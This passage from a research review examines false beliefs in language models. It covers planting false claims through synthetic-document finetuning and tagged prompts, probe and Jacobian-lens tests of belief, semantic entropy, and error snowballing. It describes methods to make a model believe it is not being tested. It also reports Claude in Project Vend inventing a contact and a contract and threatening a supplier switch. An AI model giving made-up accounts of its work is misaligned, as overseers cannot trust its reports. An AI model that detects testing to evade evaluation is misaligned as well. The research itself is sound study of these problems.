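Slocum and colleagues tested how robust the models' false claims were when challenged. They told models that their training had just included something false, and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked models to find the errors in a text based on the false claim. In a third test, a second model argued against the claim for four turns of conversation.

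Prompted models often abandoned the false claims when challenged. One had been told that Kansas voters approved the anti-abortion amendment, but when instructed to say what it really believed, it correctly answered that voters had rejected it. The finetuned model still reported that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. In debate, finetuned models often used details from the documents to try to persuade their opponent. They abandoned some of the egregious claims more readily.

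The researchers planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before it answers, and used four methods to make it reason for longer. Its belief in the claims hardly changed over as many as 1,200 tokens of reasoning. When asked about cakes, the model noted that 350°F was common advice and still chose 450°F. It changed its answer during its reasoning in no more than 10% of cases. The researchers suggest that training may not have taught models to use reasoning to question what they already believe, in which case future models might do better.

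The claims held up much less well against documents. Belief fell substantially when a simulated web search returned the true account. But for most types of claim, a search result supporting the false claim shifted the unaltered model's belief by a similar amount. The drop may therefore reflect how heavily models rely on text in their context, rather than weak belief in the claim.

The inverse-cube law shows how a model can pass one test and fail another. According to Newton's law, the force between two masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r* is

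$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *G* is a constant. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the force to a quarter. The planted law has *r*³ in place of *r*², so doubling the distance would cut it to an eighth. The finetuned model used the cube when solving physics problems. When the researchers showed it a text that asserted the inverse-cube law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false.

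Calling this simply a belief or simply a pretence would be misleading. The claim guides the model's calculations, so it partly meets Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use, but it fails on coherence. Patients with delusions can be inconsistent too, like those who claim to be Napoleon but never contact their troops. The wording of the request determines which law appears in the model's answer, so a tester who only set physics problems would overestimate how deeply the model holds the belief.

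### What do the activations show?

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on unrelated general knowledge, such as whether a sentence about an airline described a company or an artist. They then applied the probes to pairs of true and false statements about the planted claims, and counted a claim as believed if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false. Both prompting and synthetic document finetuning usually produced this reversal, except for the most egregious claims.

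This agreement between the methods casts doubt on the probe as a test of belief. The probe classified the prompted models' claims as true, even though those models often dropped them under pressure. It may register what the model is currently going along with. That would fit the finding that, when the researchers told the models to scrutinise their beliefs, the probe's reading fell more for prompted claims than for finetuned ones.

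In a stricter test, they planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which they had not trained it. For each topic, they trained a new probe to separate truth from falsehood on the other 59, then tested it on the one left out. The training topics included other planted claims, which gave the probe a better chance of finding a difference. The probes caught most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. This kind of probe could not distinguish how the model represented the missed claims from how it represented genuine knowledge.

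The probe may flag a claim for reasons other than the model's disbelief. The researchers found that it reacted partly to signs of hypothetical and unusual content. The synthetic documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have been detecting the style of this training material.

### Believing or pretending?

The clearest way to separate belief from role-play is to compare a finetuned model with one that has been told to pretend. When Slocum and colleagues asked a model to pretend that a claim was true, it did well on open questions but gave up the claim when told to scrutinise its reasoning. A person who is only acting would presumably also stop if someone were about to get hurt. Similarly, when a wrong answer would cause real harm, the pretending model used the false claim much less than the finetuned model did, for subtle claims and for events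 before the training cutoff.

The researchers put a notice on each training document explaining that it was synthetic and meant to instil a falsehood. Models still came to believe most of the claims, and the notices weakened belief only in the egregious ones. But when the researchers instead trained a model on conversations in which it was instructed to pretend, the belief disappeared once they removed the instructions. They suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers.

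In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained models to play people with outdated views. A model playing Darwin, for example, would accept that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. They compared ordinary finetuning on 300 in-character answers with Open Character Training, a more thorough method that also trains the model on descriptions of itself as the character. They also included a model with *emergent misalignment*, in which finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

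| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift on the truth probe | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona finetuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

On the probe's scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. False statements about historical evils, such as denials of atrocities, scored 0.28. Ordinary finetuning made the model identify itself as the character 98% of the time but hardly changed its internal representation of the character's false beliefs. So a model can play a character convincingly with little change in what it represents as true.

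The results for Open Character Training are harder to interpret. The model defended most of its claims, but its probe reading stayed close to the level for false statements. The researchers left the instructions to play the character in place during these tests, so the model may have defended the claims as part of the role. They also challenged it only mildly, by asking whether it was sure and remarking that many experts disagreed. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe might track something only related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

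### Can a prompt produce a belief?

Synthetic document finetuning requires a new round of training for each claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe whatever they wrote in a special tag in its instructions. Researchers could use such a model to test how an AI system behaves when it believes, for instance, that nobody is testing it.

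The researchers generated about ten thousand false claims and up to 500 documents about each. During training, every document followed a tag containing its claim, so the model learned to write as though the tagged claim were true. The researchers then put new claims in the tag and asked the model about them. Their main measure, the *belief rate*, is the share of responses in which the model acts on the claim without mentioning the tag or the instructions as its source. The measure covers the model's written reasoning as well as its answer.

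On simple questions, Qwen3-8B's belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training claims and 0.86 with 10,000. Part of the rise occurred because the model stopped citing the tag. In a smaller experiment, the original model went along with 30% of the tagged claims, but did so without naming the source only 8% of the time. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, seems to have mostly been following the tag after training, since it acted on about 90% of the claims but named the source in at least 80% of its responses.

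The new beliefs also held up less well when challenged than beliefs planted one at a time. Sutradhar and Roger told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted its claim, and counted how often it kept to the claim both times. The trained model did so more often than the original model, but less often than models finetuned on the specific claim.

They then added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on a claim without mentioning where it came from. This raised the belief rate further, to the level of claim-by-claim finetuning on some tests. But they were rewarding almost exactly what the belief rate measures. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claim any more than before, which makes the belief rate weaker evidence. In one failed run, the belief rate reached a perfect 1.0 while the model's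 reasoning shrank to almost nothing.

For this reason they also examined the activations, with a method called the *Jacobian lens*. A model processes text in successive layers, and only the last one produces scores for the next token. The lens estimates which words an earlier layer is pointing towards. If *h*ₗ is the activation at layer *l*, the word scores are

$$s_l = U \, \mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l)$$

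Here *J*ₗ is a matrix, fitted in advance, that converts the activation into the form the last layer uses, and *norm* and *U* are the model's final steps for turning activations into token scores. Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. More of these words should appear among the ten when the model is repeating something it treats as false.

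At the end of the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words for a false claim and 0.007 for a true one. A model finetuned on a single false claim averaged 0.006 for that claim and 0.324 for false claims it had not learned. The model trained to use the tag averaged 0.013 for false claims and 0.010 for true ones, so the lens output showed little sign that this model distinguished the two.

This is better evidence than the belief rate alone, since the reward did not directly involve the lens. But training also reduced the falsity words for other false statements. When these appeared in the instructions without a tag, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. The low lens reading could therefore partly reflect the trained models flagging falsehoods less in general. Before reinforcement learning, claims with fewer falsity words were no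 more likely to survive repeated challenges. Afterwards, the number of falsity words correlated moderately with survival (−0.37).

### Planted and acquired beliefs

A planted belief may differ from one that a model acquires in ordinary training, such as the belief that a seahorse emoji exists. The model with the planted belief about baking at 450°F was trained on 40,000 documents in quick succession, all supporting that figure. An ordinary misconception is more likely to come from scattered and partly contradictory text, or from no text on the subject at all. The 450°F documents also supplied details that the model could use to defend the figure in debate. A misconception without such details might be just as stable across conversations but easier to argue away.

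Slocum and colleagues found that models finetuned on documents asserting a false claim tended to bring up its subject in unrelated conversations, although mixing in web pages and marking the documents with a tag reduced this. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the claim, probably because the documents had presented it as surprising. The same question would probably not reveal a belief in the nonexistent seahorse emoji, because the emoji wouldn't seem surprising to a model that takes it for granted. The finetuning can also have side effects, such as making models more likely to accept invented things as real.

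The model's prior knowledge may also matter. It had learned that cakes bake at 350°F before researchers planted the false figure of 450°F, and some of that knowledge may remain available when it examines its answer. For the seahorse emoji, it may have no correct belief to recover. The results for planted claims could therefore underestimate how well ordinary misconceptions survive scrutiny, but the large, consistent set of documents used to plant the claims would bias the results toward an overestimate. These experiments don't show which effect is larger.

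Researchers know exactly which claims they planted in a model and how, so they can use those claims to check a test before applying it to errors of unknown origin. A test that cannot tell the finetuned cake model from one that is pretending is unlikely to do better with the seahorse emoji error.

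## Does the same false answer come back?

Researchers can ask a model the same question as often as they like and compare the answers, because a model normally carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. A psychiatrist who asked a patient about the same belief twenty times couldn't treat the replies as independent, because the patient would remember the earlier ones. Fixity is therefore the easiest of the criteria to test in a model, though it is hard to decide when two answers count as the same and what to change between attempts.

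### How much do the answers vary?

The narrow sense of *confabulation*, a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They exclude errors that a model consistently repeats because its training data were wrong, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They think these look similar to confabulations but have different causes.

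One of their examples concerns Sotorasib, a cancer drug that acts on a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. When asked what the drug targets, a model sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D, which is a different mutant. Semantic entropy, an idea that Kuhn and others had proposed in 2023, measures this kind of variation in three steps:

1. Sample: ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers at temperature 1.
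2. Group: put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together as answers to a question about the capital of France. A second language model makes these judgements.
3. Compute the entropy: work out how evenly the answers are spread over the groups.

If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the semantic entropy is

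$$SE = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose six of ten answers mean G12C and four mean G12D. Then

$$SE = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) \approx 0.67$$

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning give zero, even if their wording differs, and ten answers with ten different meanings give about 2.30. The standard version also weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, but the simple version performed about as well.

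The score does not depend on which answer is right, so ten answers of G12D would score zero, just like ten answers of G12C. It does depend on how the software groups the answers. When a model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in one answer and to 1 October 1998 in others, the software put them in separate groups because the full date entails the year but not the reverse. The entropy was high even though the model had not contradicted itself.

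Farquhar and colleagues evaluated semantic entropy using AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed over the exact wording. The wrong answers included consistent errors, which the method is not meant to detect, so these scores probably understate how well it finds confabulations. The scores also suggest that arbitrary answers made up a large share of the errors in those models, which date from 2023.

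### What has improved since?

Much of the later work concerns the grouping step. In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Li and Du (2026) point out that the groups can depend on the order in which the software compares answers, and that all-or-nothing groups cannot represent partial agreement. They instead rate the similarity of each pair of answers on a continuous scale. In tests on four small models, this usually predicted errors better than the original method. Increasing the samples from three to ten helped considerably, but increasing them to 50 added little.

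*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the entailment test with *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It groups answers whose embeddings are close together. This may be risky, because Li and Du's method did worst when it relied almost entirely on embeddings. They attribute the poor results to answers that are on the same topic but contradict each other. Such a method could easily group "G12C" with "G12D".

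*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on seven sets of questions. Depending on the set, all the sampled answers fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions that models got wrong. Standard semantic entropy is zero in all of these cases. The 99% figure, from a set of synthetic financial texts, probably exaggerates how fixed the errors were, because the researchers grouped answers by their embeddings. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49 on these texts, which is at chance, but a graded measure of similarity reached 0.75 from the same answers. Answers that the software had treated as identical must therefore have differed in ways related to their accuracy.

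Repeated sampling is still a useful check. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested several warning signs that take little compute on a language model that runs on Apple devices. Only agreement among five samples was reliably informative on both trivia questions and reasoning problems.

### Errors that do not vary

Tan and colleagues studied self-consistent errors, which such methods miss. In these errors, a model's first answer and fifteen further samples all make the same false claim. In Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much less common as size increased, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of the errors in larger models. These models are from 2024, and the trend may not extend to much larger ones.

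Semantic entropy was very good at telling inconsistent errors from correct answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.92 for inconsistent errors but only 0.52 for self-consistent ones. On science questions, it fell from 0.88 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing.

Most of this drop follows from the definition of self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues selected errors for which all the samples agreed, so the entropy across those samples is close to zero. Correct answers sometimes vary a little, which makes them look more doubtful than the errors. More informatively, methods that do not depend on agreement, including measures of the model's confidence, also did worse on self-consistent errors, though the drop was smaller.

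Fifteen matching samples are weaker evidence of fixity than they may seem. If a model has a probability *p* of giving a different answer each time, the chance that it never does so in 15 independent samples is (1 − *p*)¹⁵. The largest value of *p* that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{15} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/15} \approx 0.18$$

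The model could still give a different answer up to 18% of the time. Getting this limit below 1% would take about 300 matching samples.

Tan and colleagues sampled at a low temperature, which makes the limit looser still. When a model chooses between two tokens, an alternative with a probability of 18% at temperature 0.5 has a probability of 32% at temperature 1. So an error could pass the test for self-consistency even if the model gave another answer almost a third of the time at temperature 1. Some of these errors may be guesses that favor one answer.

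Training can also make a model's answers more alike without giving it any knowledge. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that models trained to follow instructions may give very similar answers even when they are uncertain. The entropy of those answers is then misleadingly low.

Reasoning has a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models whose written reasoning can be turned on or off, which made it possible to compare the two modes with identical weights. The measure was the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem are the same. If *n* samples are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give the answer *a*, this is

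$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If three of four wrong answers are the same, *C* is 6/12, or 0.5. For the larger model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the average *C* rose from 0.30 without reasoning to 0.49 with it. The average rose in all ten comparisons across two models and five sets of problems. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning, so the two modes failed on different problems. When Althoubi compared only problems on which both modes had made at least two errors, the increase remained in all nine cases with enough data.

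A model can repeat a wrong answer to a mathematics problem without having that answer stored in its weights, because it may make the same slip each time it works through the problem. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish such systematic failures of reasoning from confabulation. The wrong answer is also not clearly a false belief, since the model may never use it for anything else.

### Changing the question

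Repeating a prompt word for word tests whether the answer depends on the random seed, but not whether it depends on the wording. For example, a model might answer yes every time someone asks "Is there a seahorse emoji?", yet leave the seahorse out when asked to list all the sea creature emoji.

*Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) proposes a measure of how stable a model's answer is across wordings. Researchers write several versions of a question, take the model's answer to each at temperature zero, and calculate the share that agree with the most common answer. If eight of ten versions produce the same answer, the score is 0.8. Because the temperature is zero, random sampling cannot explain any disagreement. To use the measure as a test for entrenched errors, researchers would also have to check that the most common answer is false.

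Rewording a question can change whether a model answers it correctly. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 mostly older models on reworded questions about facts and mathematics. They filtered out rewordings that changed the meaning, and human checkers agreed that 92 to 98% of a sample of pairs asked exactly the same thing. Rewording usually changed a model's average accuracy by no more than five percentage points, but grades on individual questions changed in both directions. For up to 23% of the questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all the wordings.

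Some of these changes were between answering wrongly and declining to answer. On one set of difficult factual questions, GPT-3.5's grade changed for 21.8%. It answered 9.1% correctly in the original wording, and a correct answer was the most common result for 6.8%. At most 15.9% of the questions could therefore have changed to or from a correct answer, so for at least 5.9% the change must have been between a wrong answer and declining to answer.

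The grades don't record whether the model repeats the same wrong answer, which matters more for judging how fixed a false belief is. A model that gives a different wrong answer to each wording gets the grade "incorrect" every time and so appears perfectly stable.

Kim and colleagues' test has the same gap, because they checked only whether the right answer ever appeared. Their results still help rule errors out. They tried ten or more variations of each question on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B and classified the questions the models had got wrong.

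| Result across the variations | Answers only | "I don't know" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Right at least once | 62% | 64% |
| Never right, but uncertain at least once | 2% | 32% |
| Never right and never uncertain | 36% | 4% |

Most of the errors that the model never corrected seem to have been guesses, since it expressed uncertainty when instructed that it could. Only 4% remained under both conditions. The share may differ for other models, and Kim and colleagues note that more variations could only reduce the number of questions a model never gets right.

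The 4% may also underestimate fixed errors, because a single exception removes a question from this group. For the typical question in the top row, the model answered only about one rewording in seven correctly. Patients with delusions also have moments of doubt, and a clinician would not conclude from one such moment that the delusion had gone. For models too, reporting how often the same false claim appears is more informative than reporting whether it always does.

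### Changing the language

A false claim that appears only in English may depend on English phrasing or on what English speakers tend to write. Von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) collected 60,000 facts in 12 languages for *PolyFact* because models trained mostly on English often fail to express what they know in other languages. If a model gives the wrong answer in Korean but the right one in English, it may have failed to retrieve or express the fact, so saying that it simply believes the false claim would be misleading.

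Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, asked four models the same questions in six languages, sampling 20 answers per question in each language. Manev compared languages using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when the mix of answers is the same in both languages and rises as the mixes diverge. The average distance was smallest between Spanish and Swedish (0.13) and largest between Bulgarian and Korean (0.28). Answers about capital cities varied much less across languages (0.13) than answers about people's occupations (0.41).

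Some of this variation is harmless, because a person may have two nationalities or several occupations, and each language may favour a different correct answer. Researchers who compare answers across languages to test for a false belief therefore need questions with only one right answer. If the same false answer appears in languages as different as Bulgarian and Korean, the wording of the English question is unlikely to be the cause.

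### Changing the surroundings

Irrelevant text around a question can also affect the answer. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put a neutral sentence before each question and measured how far these sentences shifted the model's answers. For example, before asking which record the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they wrote that an artist might release one in any year.

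Averaged over 16 models, stability under added context separated right from wrong answers somewhat better than stability when the question was repeated or reworded. On short factual questions, the AUROC was 0.82 for added context, 0.79 for repetition and 0.77 for rewording. On high-school statistics, none of the three reached 0.6. Wu and colleagues treat stability as a sign that an answer is credible. This is true on average, but an entrenched false belief would also be stable.

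Other irrelevant details need changing too, such as the order of options in a multiple-choice question, because a model may favour an option for its position in the list. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ding in which shuffling the options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. If the model switches from a false answer to another option when the order changes, it was choosing by position rather than repeating a claim.

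Misleading context is a tougher test. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading text, such as a conversation in which other AI agents agreed on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. So an answer can repeat almost perfectly in one setting and change easily in another. But this experiment used true answers and misleading text, so it is closer to a test of resistance than of fixity. To test fixity, the added text should give the model no reason to change its answer.

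### How long does an error last?

A false answer may persist for a minute or for as long as the model is in use, depending on whether the claim is in the context, in saved notes or in the weights. Even a birthday the model guessed will probably come back if the user asks again in the same conversation, because the earlier answer is still in the context.

| When the claim returns | What may be sustaining it | How to check |
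|---|---|---|
| Later in the same conversation | The earlier answer, still in the context | Ask in a new conversation |
| In the same user's later conversations | Notes that the product has saved | Clear the notes or turn them off |
| In new conversations with no notes or web search | The weights | Vary the seed, wording, language and surrounding text |

A test of whether a false answer is fixed should therefore start with an empty context. Otherwise, the experimenter may mistake a made-up answer already in the context for a belief the model acquired in training. Clinicians face a similar problem when a patient repeats a confabulation minutes later, since the patient could hold a lasting belief or could be remembering what they just said.

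### How an invention hardens during a task

Whatever a model writes becomes part of its context, so once it has written a false claim, building on that claim may be the easiest way to continue coherently. Researchers call this *snowballing*.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) checked each factual claim in long answers against the web. In the smallest Qwen3 model tested, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.71. About 29% of that model's claims were unsupported after a supported claim, which implies roughly 50% after an unsupported one.

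Difficult topics could produce the same pattern, because a model that knows little about a subject will make several errors in a row. Chakrabarti therefore repeated the analysis using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. More direct evidence came from software that intervened between an unsupported claim and the next claim, steering the model away from tokens on which it disagreed unusually strongly with a more capable model. This prevented 21% to 60% of the follow-on errors.

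In Chakrabarti's study, larger models made fewer errors overall, but their accuracy declined more steeply over the course of an answer. The study's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable is true only in the sense of this steeper decline. On one set of questions, 75% of the largest Qwen3 model's claims had support, compared with 37% for the smallest.

Snowballing also makes confabulations harder to detect. In the 8-billion-parameter model, average semantic entropy was 0.26 for the first unsupported claim in a run and 0.17 for those that followed. The model may have picked the first claim almost at random, but the context then made the later ones more predictable. Someone who sampled only the later claims could mistake them for entrenched beliefs.

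The same thing can happen over several turns of conversation. *MM-Snowball* (2026) reports that models that process both images and text tend to treat their own earlier answers as established fact. An error about a picture in one turn can therefore lead to errors in the next, even though the picture is still available.

When AI agents pass work to one another, an invention can also become harder to check. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed invented figures through a four-stage process that turned raw numbers into a narrative and then into an approved conclusion. GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 21 percentage points between the first stage and the last. A check after the first stage, when the inventions were still plain numbers that software could compare with a reference, caught 75% of them. By the last stage, the agents may have no reason to doubt a figure, even though the model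 that invented it might have produced a different one on another run.

Agents that work for hours or days often keep notes on their goals and progress. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) lists memory among the components through which errors can spread. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) warns that an agent could take a series of costly or harmful actions based on an invented premise that nobody checked. It gives no documented case, but two that became known in 2025 fit the description fairly well.

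Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes the model playing an early Pokémon game in which a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, he wants tea, which does not exist in the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly assumed it needed the tea and spent many hours trying to find it or give it to the guard. The report uses the term *context poisoning* for a particularly severe form of this problem, in which false information about the game gets into many parts of the context, including the model's goals and its summary of progress. These errors can then take a very long time to correct, and the model may keep pursuing something impossible.

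The other case comes from Project Vend, an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office. Claude invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, which was helping with the experiment. When an employee pointed out that no such person worked there, Claude threatened to find another supplier, and later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver products to customers itself, wearing a blazer and tie. The episode ended after Claude recorded in its notes an invented meeting in which Anthropic's security staff told it that it was all an April Fool's joke. This meeting resembles a secondary confabulation, like Henry's claim that he had adopted his four children, except that it allowed Claude to drop the original story.

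Both models acted on a false claim for hours, but the claims probably had different sources. Gemini's claim about the tea came from facts about another version of the game, which it presumably learned in training, and the claim came up several times. Gemini avoided several mistakes of this kind in a second run, when the developer told it to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. Sarah seems to have appeared only in the text of one long task. Nothing would have led a fresh copy of Claude with empty notes to mention her, so the fact that the claim lasted overnight is evidence about the context, not the weights.

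## Does the model's confidence pick out the errors that last?

Finding out whether a false answer recurs takes many samples, wordings and settings. Confidence is easier to measure, sometimes from a single answer. If a model's confidence were much higher for entrenched false beliefs than for confabulations, a confidence score could replace much of that repeated questioning. Clinicians rely heavily on conviction to identify delusions. Under the rule that accompanies the Brown scale, a patient's belief counts as delusional only if it gets the maximum score for conviction.

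### Three measures of confidence

*Token probability* uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. Researchers usually take their geometric mean, so that long answers don't score lower merely for being long. For an answer of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the confidence is

$$c = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n\right)^{1/n}$$

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a score of 0.71.

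*Agreement* is the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. If 16 of 20 samples name the same ocean, agreement is 0.8.

*Stated confidence* is the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, such as "I am 80% sure", given with the answer or in reply to a later question. In a related method, P(True), researchers show the model its answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of the token "True" as the measure of confidence.

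Confidence is well *calibrated* if it matches accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model's token probabilities and its stated confidence are not interchangeable measures, because either can be well calibrated when the other is poorly calibrated.

Token probability applies to particular wordings, so it can understate a model's confidence in an answer. If the model divides its probability between "1 October" and "October 1", each gets a lower score even though the date is the same. Measuring agreement across repeated answers avoids this if the software groups the answers by meaning. But agreement is also the usual measure of how fixed an error is, so it can't provide independent evidence that confident errors are the fixed ones.

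Token probability also depends on the text before the answer. Using five open models and four sets of questions, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer the same and changed only the text before it. The average score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a best guess and a probability. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed which was better calibrated, token probability or stated confidence.

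A different weakness of stated confidence is that developers can train it. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after a model was trained to state its confidence more accurately, most of its errors came with low confidence, and its reasoning was no less accurate. Without this training, a model's claim to be certain may therefore reflect a habit of phrasing. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the stated confidence of seven frontier models was too uninformative to count as a valid signal. Kim and Kang also had models rate answers, and the models' stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

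### Confident errors as delusions

Xu and colleagues built their definition of a delusion on confidence alone. They asked open models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, which come from real web searches. They then averaged the model's confidence over the questions it had answered correctly. An error with confidence *c* is a delusion if

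$$c > \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j \in R} c_j$$

where *R* is the set of correctly answered questions. All other errors are ordinary hallucinations.

The share of errors that qualified on TriviaQA varied greatly with the measure.

| Measure of confidence | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 21% | 23% | 32% |
| Agreement | 32% | 42% | 17% |
| P(True) | 49% | 72% | 43% |
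| Stated with the answer | 78% | 30% | 92% |
| Stated afterwards | 77% | 28% | 92% |

The ranking of the measures also changes from model to model. The most errors counted as delusions under stated confidence in the two small models, but under P(True) in the large one. Averaging token probability, agreement and P(True) gave a delusion rate of 23% for the smaller Qwen model and 34% for the larger. The larger model got fewer questions wrong (25%, against 40%), but on most of these measures its errors were no less likely to be made with high confidence.

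Part of the variation comes from the threshold, which is the model's mean confidence in its correct answers. Suppose a model answers five questions correctly, with confidence of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.59. The 0.59 lowers the mean to 0.88, so an error at 0.90 counts as a delusion. But the median is 0.95, and the model was more confident in three of its five correct answers than in the error.

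Xu and colleagues' figures suggest that this matters in practice. They repeated the analysis after replacing each score with its rank among all the answers, which limits the influence of a few very low scores. On P(True), the share of errors that counted as delusions fell from 49% to 19% for the smaller Qwen model and from 72% to 36% for the larger one, so at least half of the delusions on that measure depended on how the scores were spread out. On the smaller model's stated confidence, ranking hardly changed the share, perhaps because the model gave the same figure for so many answers.

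The threshold also depends on the model and the questions. An error made with 0.85 confidence counts as a delusion if the model's correct answers average 0.80. If adding easier questions raises that average to 0.90, the same error counts as an ordinary hallucination, even though the model's confidence in it hasn't changed.

### Are confident errors harder to give up?

A definition with an arbitrary threshold could still be useful if the errors above the threshold behaved differently from those below it. Xu and colleagues tested this in three ways.

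First, they told models to say "I don't know" when unsure, using six versions of the instruction. With the version that produced the most refusals, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 40% of the TriviaQA questions where it had made confident errors and 70% of those where it had made ordinary errors. It declined 42% of all questions, more than it had got wrong, so it must also have withheld many correct answers.

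Second, they finetuned models on 10,000 questions, replacing the wrong answers with "I don't know". When these replacements made up 10% of the training examples, the Llama model declined 22% of the questions on which it had made confident errors and 44% of those on which it had made ordinary errors. At 90%, the figures were 96% and 99%, but the model was then declining 93% of all questions.

Third, they showed models their earlier answers and asked each model to reflect and to reply "I insist" only if it found nothing to improve. Models gave this reply more often for their confident errors than for their ordinary ones.

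These results are consistent with one another and show that the confidence scores predict some of the model's behaviour, but they are weaker evidence of entrenchment than they may seem. An instruction to decline when unsure should affect the least confident answers first, whether or not the confident ones express a belief. The reflection test gave the model no new information, so a model that kept its answer was not ignoring any evidence.

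### What makes a model confident in an error?

Xu and colleagues also tried to create confident errors, using questions about fictional entities so that the model's existing knowledge would not interfere. They finetuned a model on a mix of correct and wrong answers, and varied how many of the wrong answers to each question were identical, from all of them down to a quarter, with the rest varying at random.

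Confident errors became more common as the proportion of wrong answers in the training data grew, and they increased fastest when the wrong answers agreed. When the wrong answers were scattered, confident errors increased more slowly, and in some conditions they became rarer. One would expect this of a system that learns from frequencies. If twenty documents give the same wrong date, they all raise the model's confidence in that date, whereas twenty different dates leave it with low confidence in any one of them.

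Even when all the training answers were correct, the model made confident errors on 206 of about 30,000 questions. On average, each of the 206 had 27 similarly worded questions in the training data that all had the same answer, which may have drawn the model to the wrong answer. When Xu and colleagues removed questions that closely resembled the 206 or shared an answer with them, then retrained the model, the rate of confident errors fell by 79%. But their rule, read literally, would also remove the 206 questions themselves, so part of the improvement may have come from dropping the hardest questions.

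### Which remedies work on confident errors?

Delusions are supposed to resist evidence, so the most important comparison is what happened when models received some. Xu and colleagues gave three models 20 retrieved passages with each TriviaQA question. In a separate experiment, they had other models answer the same questions and discarded an answer unless enough of them agreed. The table shows how much each remedy reduced the two kinds of error. For the second remedy, at least one other model had to agree.

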